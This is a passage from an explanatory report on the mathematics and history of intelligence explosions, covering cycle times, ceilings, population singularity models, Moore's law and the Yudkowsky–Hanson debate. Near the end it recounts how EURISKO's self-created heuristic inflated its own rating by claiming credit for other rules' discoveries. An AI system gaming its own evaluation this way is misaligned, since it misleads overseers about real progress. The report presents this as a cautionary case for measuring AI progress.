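At the start, the feedback exponent p is close to 1.5, which would imply a singularity in about two years if it lasted. Instead, the growth rate peaks when A reaches 25 and has almost collapsed two years later. The other process's share of compute, shown in the last column, would give an earlier warning than the growth rate. It has risen from 1 to 10 per cent by the time A reaches 10, while growth is still speeding up.

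Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run. Better model architectures are harder to verify. A company could therefore try to predict a slowdown by recording which parts of the training process AI is improving and what share of the total cost comes from the other parts. The forecast would fail if AI began to improve those parts too, because progress would then speed up again.

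### Hard ceilings

Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Jafari and colleagues combine this limit with limits on power, cooling, memory and bandwidth to cap the pace of improvement. But chips use far more than this minimum. A chip that used a trillionth of a joule per operation, and erased 100 bits each time, would use about 3.5 million times the minimum, so its energy efficiency could still double almost 22 times. Landauer's limit also applies only to computations that erase information, and better algorithms could get more capability from each operation.

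The supply of chips and electricity is a much nearer constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, which requires ever more factories, power and money. They also report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Higher revenue can pay for more chips, but spending can't grow faster than the economy forever. If spending on AI compute were 1 per cent of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed today's entire output in just over four years.

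Slower growth in compute would not necessarily stop progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46 per cent of the growth in METR's time horizon and compute for the rest. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 285 days. The slowdown would be greater if algorithmic progress depends on more compute for experiments.

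Researchers disagree about whether data will become scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which would make the supply of good data a serious constraint. They also cite work by Ho and colleagues suggesting that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data. Filtering pretraining text probably brings a one-time gain. Companies may find it easier to keep expanding the supply of tasks for later training, and AI systems could help design them. Ord points out that the available data contain little about skills that people can't easily put into words, or about the context in which people use those skills. A data shortage could therefore limit some abilities while AI research continues to accelerate.

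A best possible algorithm must also exist for a given task and amount of computation, but nobody knows how far current algorithms are from it. Ord adds that the best possible neural network may fall well short of the best possible algorithm of any kind. Improvement could stop at that lower level, or earlier if systems become too large and complex to improve. Intelligence explosions might therefore end at different levels, depending on the systems that started them.

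A ceiling can exist but take effect too late to matter. If growth is logistic and the ceiling, K, is a million times today's level, about 20 doublings are possible, and growth barely slows during most of them.

| Doublings completed | A | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 99.9 per cent |
| 15 | about 33,000 | 97 per cent |
| 17 | about 131,000 | 87 per cent |
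| 18 | about 262,000 | 74 per cent |
| 19 | about 524,000 | 48 per cent |

A reaches half its ceiling after about 13 years if it initially doubles every eight months, and after 20 months if it initially doubles every month. An error in the estimated ceiling changes this timing little. Raising K a thousandfold, from a million to a billion, delays the halfway point by only ten of the initial doubling times, or less than seven years in the slower case and ten months in the faster one. The ceiling would keep the total gain below tenfold only if it were less than three and a half doublings above today's level.

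## How does the length of a development cycle limit the speed?

Most of the models so far treat improvement as continuous, so a gain in efficiency speeds up research the moment it occurs. In practice, developers first have to build the gain into a new system, then test and deploy that system. Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long an improvement takes to go once round the loop and lead to better research.

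Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If a cycle lasts T and multiplies A by m, then

doubling time = T / log₂(m)

A one-second cycle that doubles A has the same doubling time as a two-second cycle that quadruples it. Doubling time can therefore fall either because cycles get shorter or because each cycle increases A by a larger factor, but only shorter cycles can produce a singularity.

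Suppose every cycle takes a year and squares A, which starts at 2. A is then 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 after each of the first four years, and the average doubling time falls from 12 months in the first year to about six weeks in the fourth. A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. But an observer who saw the doubling time halve every year might wrongly forecast a singularity.

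### Ord's theorem

Ord models development as a series of cycles in real time, which can differ in length. During each cycle A stays constant, and at the end it jumps. He proves that A has a singularity if and only if the total length of the cycles is finite and the total gain is unbounded. The proof takes three steps if the gains are never negative.

1. If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on every date.
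2. If the gains have a finite total, A never exceeds its starting level plus that total, however many cycles there are.
3. If the cycle times have a finite total and the gains don't, choose any level of A. Some cycle takes A past that level, and it ends before the total time is up, because later cycles also take some time. This is true of every level, so A passes all of them before a definite date.

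Cycle times can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. The third and fourth together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on, so the total time is infinite. If the nth cycle takes 1/2^n years instead, infinitely many cycles take one year in total.

| Cycles completed | Time taken if the nth cycle takes 1/n years | Time taken if the nth cycle takes 1/2^n years |
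|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | just under 1 year |
| 1,000 | 7.5 years | just under 1 year |
| 1 million | 14.4 years | just under 1 year |
| All | infinite | 1 year |

In the 1/n case, the millionth cycle takes only 32 seconds, but the cycles still aren't shrinking fast enough.

The size of the gains hardly affects whether there is a singularity. Ord compares two processes, which we can start with A at 1. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A is a 620-digit number after about two years, but it never reaches infinity. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A grows by only about 69 in the first fifty years, but it reaches infinity after about a hundred. Over the next decade, the process without a singularity is therefore the greater concern.

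Discrete cycles also prevent A from reaching infinity in finite time when the feedback exponent is above 1. With p = 1.5, the continuous equation reached infinity after two years. If the gains arrive only at the end of each month, this delays the explosion by less than a year. A is about 67 after two years, 38,000 six months later, and more than 300 trillion four months after that.

### Solomonoff's shrinking cycles

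Solomonoff (1985) argued in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that AI could speed up the research that makes computers cheaper and faster. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems do this research and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After each doubling, the time left until year four equals the time that doubling took, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

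Solomonoff's own equations assume that AI systems gradually join the human researchers, at a rate that depends on spending. The cost of computing initially halves every four years. If one year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human computer science community, the equations reach infinity in under five years. At a tenth of that spending they take about 11 years, and at a hundredth more than 21. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought research capacity could grow at least a hundredfold first.

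Now suppose no cycle in the simplified version can take less than three months, perhaps because building and testing new hardware takes that long. Computer speed starts at 1.

| Time | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 10 years | – | about 540 million |

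From year 3.5 onwards, the speed doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. That cap on the growth rate comes partly from the assumption that each cycle doubles the speed. In the next table, every cycle lasts three months, A starts at 2 and the gain varies.

| Effect of each cycle | A after 1 year | A after 3 years | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds 1 | 6 | 14 | falls |
| adds 10 per cent | 2.9 | 6.3 | constant, 46 per cent a year |
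| doubles A | 32 | 8,192 | constant, 16-fold a year |
| squares A | 65,536 | a 1,234-digit number | rises without limit |

A minimum cycle time rules out a singularity in every row, but it caps the growth rate only if something also limits the percentage gain per cycle.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how far one could weaken the assumption that computers improve exponentially. He found that growth is exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but reaches infinity in finite time if computing power rises with the square of knowledge. Similarly, in the cycle model, the cycle times add up to infinity if the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, but to only 1.64 times the length of the first cycle if it is n² times as fast.

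Moravec (2003) then used logarithms to narrow the boundary in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. In the cycle model, a singularity does not occur if machines become n log n times as fast, but it does if they become n(log n)² times as fast.

### More research cannot remove the delay

The earlier example of a company whose lucky discovery put it slightly ahead of its expected path ignored the delay before gains return. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes this delay, τ. Let R be the reproduction number and d the rate at which the lead would shrink without feedback, because research has become harder. Since d is proportional to the pace of research, doubling the pace doubles it. The lead then grows at a rate s that satisfies

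s + d = R × d × e^(−sτ)

The last factor appears because today's feedback comes from the smaller lead the company had τ years ago. Dividing both sides by d gives s/d + 1 = R × e^(−sτ). When research is very fast, s/d is close to zero, and s approaches ln(R)/τ. In this limit, the lead grows by a factor of R every τ years, and extra research can't make it grow faster.

With R = 1.5, the lead has the following doubling times.

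| d, per year | No delay | One-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 19 months | 28 months |
| 10 | 51 days | 108 days | 12 months |
| 100 | 5 days | 58 days | 10.5 months |
| Limit | 0 | 52 days | 10.3 months |

With a six-month delay, making research ten times faster cuts the doubling time from 28 months to 12, but another tenfold increase shortens it by less than two months. After the first increase, cutting the delay to one month would shorten it far more. Burtsev uses a six-month delay in his main scenarios, which he chose as a plausible value and did not measure.

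The formula limits how quickly a lead grows, not how quickly capability grows. It measures the lead on a logarithmic scale, so a company that is 10 per cent ahead in efficiency would be 21 per cent ahead after one doubling of its lead and 46 per cent after two.

### How long do real cycles take?

The training run is often the longest single step in building a model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) puts it at about three months for a leading model, compared with one to two years between releases. Training runs have been getting longer even as AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI estimates that training times for leading language models have grown by about 40 per cent a year since 2020.

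Epoch AI expects this trend to end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months are probably not worth it. A developer who starts later can use better algorithms and chips. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date and uses the technology available when it starts. If that technology improves at a continuous rate g, a run of length T achieves results in proportion to T × e^(−gT), which is highest when T = 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips giving 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, the best length is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate.

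This is a maximum length for a run, but slowing the loop requires a minimum. The maximum also falls as algorithmic progress speeds up. If the continuous rate of progress were ten times higher, the best length would be about a month, so acceleration would encourage companies to shorten their cycles.

The intervals between releases are easier to observe. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that leaders stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. But these changes involve several companies, so seven weeks is not the length of any one company's development cycle.

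OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about 11 weeks later, on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Taken at face value, this implies a doubling time of about 47 days or less for cost efficiency on this test. *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis found a smaller drop in cost, from $6.24 to $4.00 per task. That implies a doubling time of about 117 days, ignoring the new model's higher score.

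Neither figure is a generation time, nor is the 11-week interval. The interval between releases could be shorter than the time improvements take to return as better research, because a company can work on several models at once, much as a factory can finish a car every minute although each car takes a day to build. It could also be longer, because a company can use a new model in its own research long before releasing it. Ord suggests that it may be good policy to require leading companies to report their generation times, because these matter so much to how an explosion would unfold.

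Ord's examples of other loops range from seconds for redesigning a scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions) to months for improving pretraining and decades for replacing the lithography used to print the most advanced chips. Post-training, which trains an existing model further, also avoids the wait for a new model trained from scratch.

For chips, too, a doubling time is weak evidence of how long a development cycle takes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. But this total can double without a new generation of hardware if factories make more chips of an existing design.

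### Does retraining block acceleration?

If every new generation of AI has to be trained from scratch, the training run could become the slow part of the development cycle. Forethought argues that this would delay acceleration but not prevent it. Its rough central estimate is that if AI research were fully automated and no retraining were needed, software efficiency would have to double five times before progress became twice as fast. With retraining, the training run must also take half as long for the whole cycle to become twice as fast. One more doubling of efficiency achieves this, because developers can then train an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time.

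The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five. The feedback exponent p falls from 1.2 to about 1.17, and acceleration from the same starting pace takes 20 per cent longer. Retraining has a larger effect on faster explosions. If progress would otherwise double in speed after every doubling of efficiency, retraining lowers p from 2 to 1.5.

This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while training still takes 100 or 30 days. The table shows how many months each simulation takes to reach infinity.

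| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The rows also differ in how fast software improves at the start, but in each row a 100-day first run makes the explosion take at least three times as long as it would without retraining.

All these simulations reach infinity because they have no minimum cycle time. They retrain the AI continuously, and each better algorithm immediately makes the training more effective. In the theoretical argument, developers can likewise halve the training time repeatedly, which requires splitting the work among more and more chips running in parallel. If the cycle time has any fixed minimum, Ord's theorem rules out the singularity.

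However, the minimum might take effect very late. If training runs start at 100 days and can't take less than a week, they can halve in length almost four times. At six doublings of efficiency per halving, A would rise more than eight-million-fold before the minimum stopped the acceleration.

### Short loops and long ones

Some minimum cycle time almost certainly exists, since every computation takes time. A singularity is therefore easier to rule out from the cycle time than from the feedback exponent, which nobody can measure at levels of A that AI hasn't reached. But a very short minimum wouldn't limit growth in practice. If each cycle took one second and raised A by 1 per cent, A would grow in a day by a factor with 374 digits.

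A long minimum time for one kind of improvement also has little effect if developers can make progress another way. Suppose retraining takes six months and doubles A, which gives fourfold growth a year. If post-training adds one more doubling after each retraining run and then stops helping until the next, growth is 16-fold a year and still depends on retraining. If post-training could double A every month indefinitely, growth would be 4,096-fold a year, and retraining time would no longer limit it.

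The limit therefore depends on the shortest loop that can keep producing gains without help from slower ones. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because a scaffold can improve an unchanged model only so much. Eth and Davidson think workarounds could let a runaway loop continue even though training from scratch takes months. To settle this, researchers would have to measure how far post-training and scaffolds can improve a model before it needs retraining. They can't work that out from the length of training runs.

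If the slower loops set the pace, Ord expects capability to grow exponentially at the pace of human research at first, then accelerate as AI shortens the cycles. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much faster rate, until capability approaches a ceiling.

The total acceleration then depends on how much shorter the cycles can become. If they shrink from a year to a month and the percentage gain per cycle stays the same, progress becomes 12 times as fast. An A that used to triple every year would grow more than 500,000-fold in a year. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up, without a singularity or further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

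## What does the history of population and computing show?

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Their equation is a power law like the ones in recent models of AI research, and its predictions can be compared with more than six decades of later population data.

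Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be different, because they communicate and can work together against nature. They let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, which becomes infinite at t₀. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population over almost two thousand years and got a k of 0.99, a K of 179 billion and a t₀ in late 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years. The estimates were typically within about 7 per cent of the curve. Because k is so close to 1, the feedback exponent p is about 2, so the growth rate is proportional to population and each doubling takes about half the time left until t₀.

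The table compares the equation with later population estimates, in billions. The estimates up to 1990 are those used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), and the last is from the UN (2024).

| Year | Equation | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

The equation predicted world population well for three decades after publication. A 1987 paper in Umpleby's list of responses was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell behind the forecast only around 1993, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026).

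The growth rate gave a much earlier warning. It peaked at over 2 per cent a year in 1963 and fell below 1 per cent by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). Under the equation, growth should have averaged 2.4 per cent a year during the 1980s, but in Kremer's figures it averaged only 1.8. The population level still looked right because it had been slightly above the curve, so anyone who checked only the number of people would have missed the change for years.

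Fertility explains most of the slowdown. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* gives about 5.3 births per woman in 1963 and 2.2 in 2026. Von Foerster and his colleagues started from fertility and mortality but replaced both with a single function of N, so their final equation did not allow a larger population to have fewer children. They suggested a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to keep family size just above two children. Fertility fell most of the way to that level without any such worldwide control.

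Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't believe the literal prediction. Critics pointed out that population can't double in less time than a pregnancy takes. A nine-month minimum doubling time rules out the singularity, but on the fitted curve it would have had no effect until about May 2025, when the equation gives 120 billion people. Falling fertility began to slow growth about sixty years earlier.

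### More people, more ideas

Kremer gave the population equation an economic mechanism. Let T be the level of technology, and suppose that land is fixed and receives a third of output. Income per person is then proportional to T × N^(−1/3), because more people have to share the same land. The feedback works as follows:

1. Better technology raises income, and population grows until income returns to its old level. For T × N^(−1/3) to stay constant, N must rise with the cube of T, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people.
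2. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and any number of people can use an invention. Technology therefore grows at a rate of gN, where g is research productivity per person.
3. Population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms, which gives dN/dt = 3gN².

This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. Kremer tested it on population estimates that begin a million years ago. Across 37 periods, the growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people (standard error 0.03). When he estimated the power of N in the growth rate from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, which correspond to a p between 1.9 and 2.4.

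Kremer also found a natural experiment in the rising seas at the end of the last ice age, which cut off several regions from one another. If population drives technology, the larger regions should have advanced faster, since they started with more people. The table gives the regions' population densities around 1500, when contact resumed, and the densities from Kremer's model, which he calibrated to match the Old World.

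| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.031 |

Kremer judged that technology in the four regions followed the same order as land area, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools. The sizes of the differences fit the model less well than the ranking does. The model puts the density of the Americas at less than a sixth of the estimate, and matching the Old World requires feedback about six times as strong as the regression found. The four regions also differ in many ways besides population, including land quality.

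In a fuller version of the model, the acceleration ended because of the growth it had produced. Population takes time to respond to higher income, so as technology improves faster, population growth can no longer keep pace and income rises. At high incomes, people have fewer children. In the terms used for AI, research effort rose strongly with capability for most of history, and then this response weakened.

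### One set of numbers, two histories

Most of Kremer's figures before 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Many of these are little more than guesses, and McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy. Kremer argued that random errors would hide the relationship he found, because an underestimate at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast. This argument doesn't apply to systematic errors, but he also noted that McEvedy and Jones seem to have believed in a different pattern from his, in which population jumps after a major invention and then levels off.

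Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* finds very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does. He traces Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one source.

Long-run series of economic output don't provide an independent check. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that Brad De Long built his series partly from Kremer's population figures, and that Angus Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500.

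A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* points out that the growth rate doesn't have to be proportional to the size of the economy to produce a singularity. It can be proportional to any positive power of that size, and the commenter estimates a power of about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, or a p of 1.55. This is correct for a power law, but it doesn't answer Garfinkel's point that a few separate jumps could produce the same estimate. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

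Hanson (2000) fitted De Long's series with three exponential growth modes for the world economy: hunting, farming and industry. In this model, the growth rate was roughly constant within each mode and jumped about a hundredfold from one mode to the next. Kremer fitted a smooth hyperbola to largely the same population figures.

If growth follows a hyperbola, past growth rates indicate when the next acceleration will come, but if it follows a staircase, a long period of steady growth gives forecasters little evidence of the date or size of the next step. Hanson thought his pattern weakly suggested a new growth mode within a century, in which the economy would double in days.

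### Computers that help design computers

Chip designers use computers to lay out and test new chips, so each generation of chips helps people design the next. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, calls this "weak recursion" and considers it the historical norm. Earlier examples include smiths using iron tools to make more iron and railways carrying the materials for more railways. In "strong recursion", a technology would plan and build its own successor. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

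Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated the effective number of researchers behind this growth by dividing spending on semiconductor research by the wages of skilled workers. They found that keeping up the doubling had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year, while research effort grew by about 6.8 per cent.

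In Jones's model, the ratio of these growth rates gives a value of about 5 for r, the returns to research. Although this is far above the threshold of 1, chip progress didn't accelerate, because better chips didn't automatically produce more chip researchers. People had to supply most of the additional effort.

Better chips must have supplied some of the research effort too. Dividing spending by wages misses this contribution, because a dollar spent on computing counts the same in 1975 and 2005, although it bought vastly more computation in 2005. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in chip density adds s per cent to research effort, and that people supply the rest. True effort then grows at (1 − s) × 6.8 + s × 35 per cent a year. Dividing 35 by that figure gives a corrected r, and multiplying that r by s gives the loop gain, G.

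| s | True growth in effort | r | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 per cent | 5.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 per cent | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 15.3 per cent | 2.3 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 20.9 per cent | 1.7 | 0.84 |

In this model, G has to be below 1 in every row. If it were 1 or more, the growing human effort would have made chips improve faster and faster. We should therefore expect steady exponential progress from a real loop with a gain below 1 and a steadily growing outside input. The feedback could still have been important. If s was 0.3, human effort without help from better chips would have sustained growth of only about 11 per cent a year instead of 35.

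That outside input can't grow at 6.8 per cent forever. World population never grew much faster than 2 per cent a year, so the industry had to draw people and money from elsewhere.

### Did computing itself accelerate?

Transistor counts only go back to the middle of the twentieth century, but the economist William Nordhaus traced computing performance back to hand calculation in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He measured how much standard computing work a given amount of money would buy. Performance improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure, with a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. In an earlier version from 2001, he estimated that performance improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war. After 1940, growth averaged 55 per cent a year, or a doubling about every 19 months.

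In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil claimed that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially, which would make the growth in computing speed per dollar doubly exponential. He also argued that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits, as transistors did from vacuum tubes.

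The two accounts differ most before 1950. Three-year doublings would have made computing about 10,000 times cheaper between 1910 and 1950, but Nordhaus found that most of the early improvement came only near the end of that period. A smooth curve fitted to a flat stretch followed by rapid exponential growth will bend upwards, so a single break could explain much of Kurzweil's double exponential. The population data have the same ambiguity.

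Later figures count against Kurzweil's version. If the doubling time for computation per dollar had kept shrinking, it would now be well below a year. But Epoch AI reports that computation per dollar for AI chips grows 1.35-fold each year, which means it doubles about every 2.3 years. The comparison is imperfect because Kurzweil tracked general computers, but an acceleration would be likely to show up in AI chips, which have had enormous investment.

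### A program that revised its own rules

People stayed in charge of the research behind Moore's law. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to automate more of the loop in the late 1970s and early 1980s. His first program, AM, explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. It rediscovered known concepts and then slowed down. Lenat thought it had moved beyond the area where its fixed heuristics were useful. He therefore designed EURISKO to store heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so the program could apply its heuristics to one another and create new ones.

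EURISKO's best-known success was in a naval-style wargame about designing fleets of spaceships. Lenat won the national tournament with fleets that he and the program had developed, first in 1981 and again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and EURISKO about 40, and said that neither could have won alone. Lenat reviewed the program's results and steered it towards the promising ones, so he was a large part of the feedback loop.

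The gains didn't keep compounding. Lenat and John Seely Brown gave one reason in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM made small changes to short pieces of Lisp code. In elementary mathematics, many of these pieces correspond to a meaningful concept, so a small change often led to something interesting. As the pieces grew longer, a much smaller share of the changes were useful. Lenat and Brown thought the same method would work on heuristics only with a better representation, much of which people had to devise.

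Lenat also found that one of EURISKO's new heuristics had inflated its own rating. EURISKO rated heuristics partly by the discoveries they had contributed to, and this one added its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Its rating rose almost to the maximum. A company that measures only the ratings a system gives itself could mistake this kind of inflation for rapid progress.

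Lenat later decided that such programs needed far more general knowledge, and from 1984 he worked on Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Nobody measured EURISKO's rate of improvement against its level, so we can't calculate a feedback exponent for it. Other researchers couldn't examine the code for decades, and the explanation rests mainly on Lenat's own account. Still, the case shows that a program can rewrite its own methods and have a loop gain well below 1.

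### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, discussed EURISKO and much of this history in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. He later set out his position in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The paper's central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more thinking power a mind gains by using its thinking power to improve itself.

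Yudkowsky's best argument is that the most important variable, the human brain, stayed almost the same throughout economic history while knowledge and tools grew enormously. If people with unchanging brains could sustain exponential growth in technology, researchers whose speed and ability rose with that technology should achieve faster than exponential growth. He applied the same reasoning to Moore's law by imagining chip designers who run on the chips they design, much as Solomonoff had.

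He also pointed to human evolution. Brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and natural selection didn't seem to take longer and longer to find each improvement. On this view, better brain designs don't become drastically harder to find, at least up to the human level. This is evidence about diminishing returns, not feedback, because our ancestors didn't use their growing intelligence to redesign their brains. Brains may also have become more useful as culture accumulated, which would have hidden some of the diminishing returns.

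Hanson accepts that growth could become extremely fast, and forecasts an economy that doubles in days. He objects most strongly to the idea that one small project could improve itself past everyone else. In his reading of history, progress comes mostly from a very large number of modest innovations that people copy, trade and combine. The first farmers and industrial firms gained from being early, but they couldn't keep the rest of the world from joining in. He expects AI to need a similarly large stock of specialised knowledge that no single team can produce.

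He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory deliberately used its computer tools to build better ones in the 1960s. It developed the mouse and much of modern interactive computing. If such a local loop easily led to runaway growth, the laboratory might have outgrown the rest of the industry. Instead, other organisations adopted its ideas. Yudkowsky could reply that better tools did not make Engelbart's engineers more intelligent, so most of the loop was missing.

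Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree partly about Burtsev's matrix of spillovers between laboratories. Yudkowsky thinks one laboratory's internal reproduction number could rise well above 1. Hanson expects most of the gain to pass between many organisations, so that the whole economy accelerates together. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by measuring total progress. They would have to measure how much of each gain stays inside the organisation that made it.

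Hanson's case rests on transitions that actually happened, but there have been only two since hunting, and he dates them with the same weak data as everyone else. Yudkowsky's case depends on a change that no economy has undergone. The historical record gives good reason to doubt that feedback alone is enough for an explosion, but we can't infer from it what happens when the researchers themselves improve.

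### Replacing the slow part of the loop

AI would restore the link between income and population that broke in the 1960s, when higher income stopped producing more people. In a review of *1960 The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, a reader observes that AI systems can copy themselves, so population growth would no longer be the main constraint. A child takes about two decades to become a researcher, whereas a company can start another copy of an AI as soon as it has a free chip.

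This looks explosive on Kremer's numbers. He combined the historical record with modern growth rates of 2 per cent a year for productivity and 1 per cent for population to get a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. If the number of researchers rose in proportion to technology, as it does in models of automated AI research, p would be 1 + 1.2 − 0.6, or 1.6.

This result for the whole economy depends on counting everyone as a potential researcher. Bloom and his colleagues instead counted actual research effort in the United States, which rose about 23-fold from the 1930s, or roughly 4 per cent a year. If we keep productivity growth at 2 per cent, r falls from 2 to 0.5. The same substitution of AI for people then gives a p below 1, and growth slows.

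Computing is more favourable to acceleration. In the table for Moore's law, r is above 1 whatever share of the work we attribute to better chips, because chip density grew much faster than human effort. In that model, progress would have accelerated if computers had done all the research and their number had stayed the same. But chip research also needs factories, test equipment and new materials, and faster design doesn't speed up factory construction. As with AI research, an r for all inputs together doesn't show what faster design alone could achieve.

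We also have no reason to expect AI to undergo the damping that stopped population growth. People chose to have fewer children as they became richer, but an AI company will usually buy more chips when it has more money. The link between money and chip purchases could still weaken for other reasons, for instance if investors lose patience or chips become scarce. We could detect that by recording how much research effort grows after each gain in capability. In the population data, population growth fell below the path given by the equation more than a decade before population itself did.

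## How strong is the feedback inside AI companies now?

To measure the feedback inside an AI company, we would need to compare how much research it completes with its current AI to how much the same staff would complete with the same compute and an older model. Outsiders can't observe this difference. They see staff, compute and AI capability all growing together, and any of these could explain a faster pace of research.

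Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic came to make up more of the total, which can happen even if no single company's growth speeds up.

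A feedback loop whose gain, G, is below one can also look at first like one whose gain is above one. Suppose efficiency triples and training compute grows 4.5-fold every year, and then AI begins to help with research. The table shows how fast capability then grows, on a scale like the ECI's, as a multiple of the pace before AI helped. The returns to research are 1 in both columns, but λ and β are 0.3 instead of 1 in the second, so research responds more slowly to extra effort.

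| Time since AI began to help | G = 0.5 | G = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Later | levels off at 2.0 | infinite after about 3 years |

After one year, an observer could hardly tell these loops apart. A company whose pace has doubled might be near its new steady rate or at the start of an explosion.

### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

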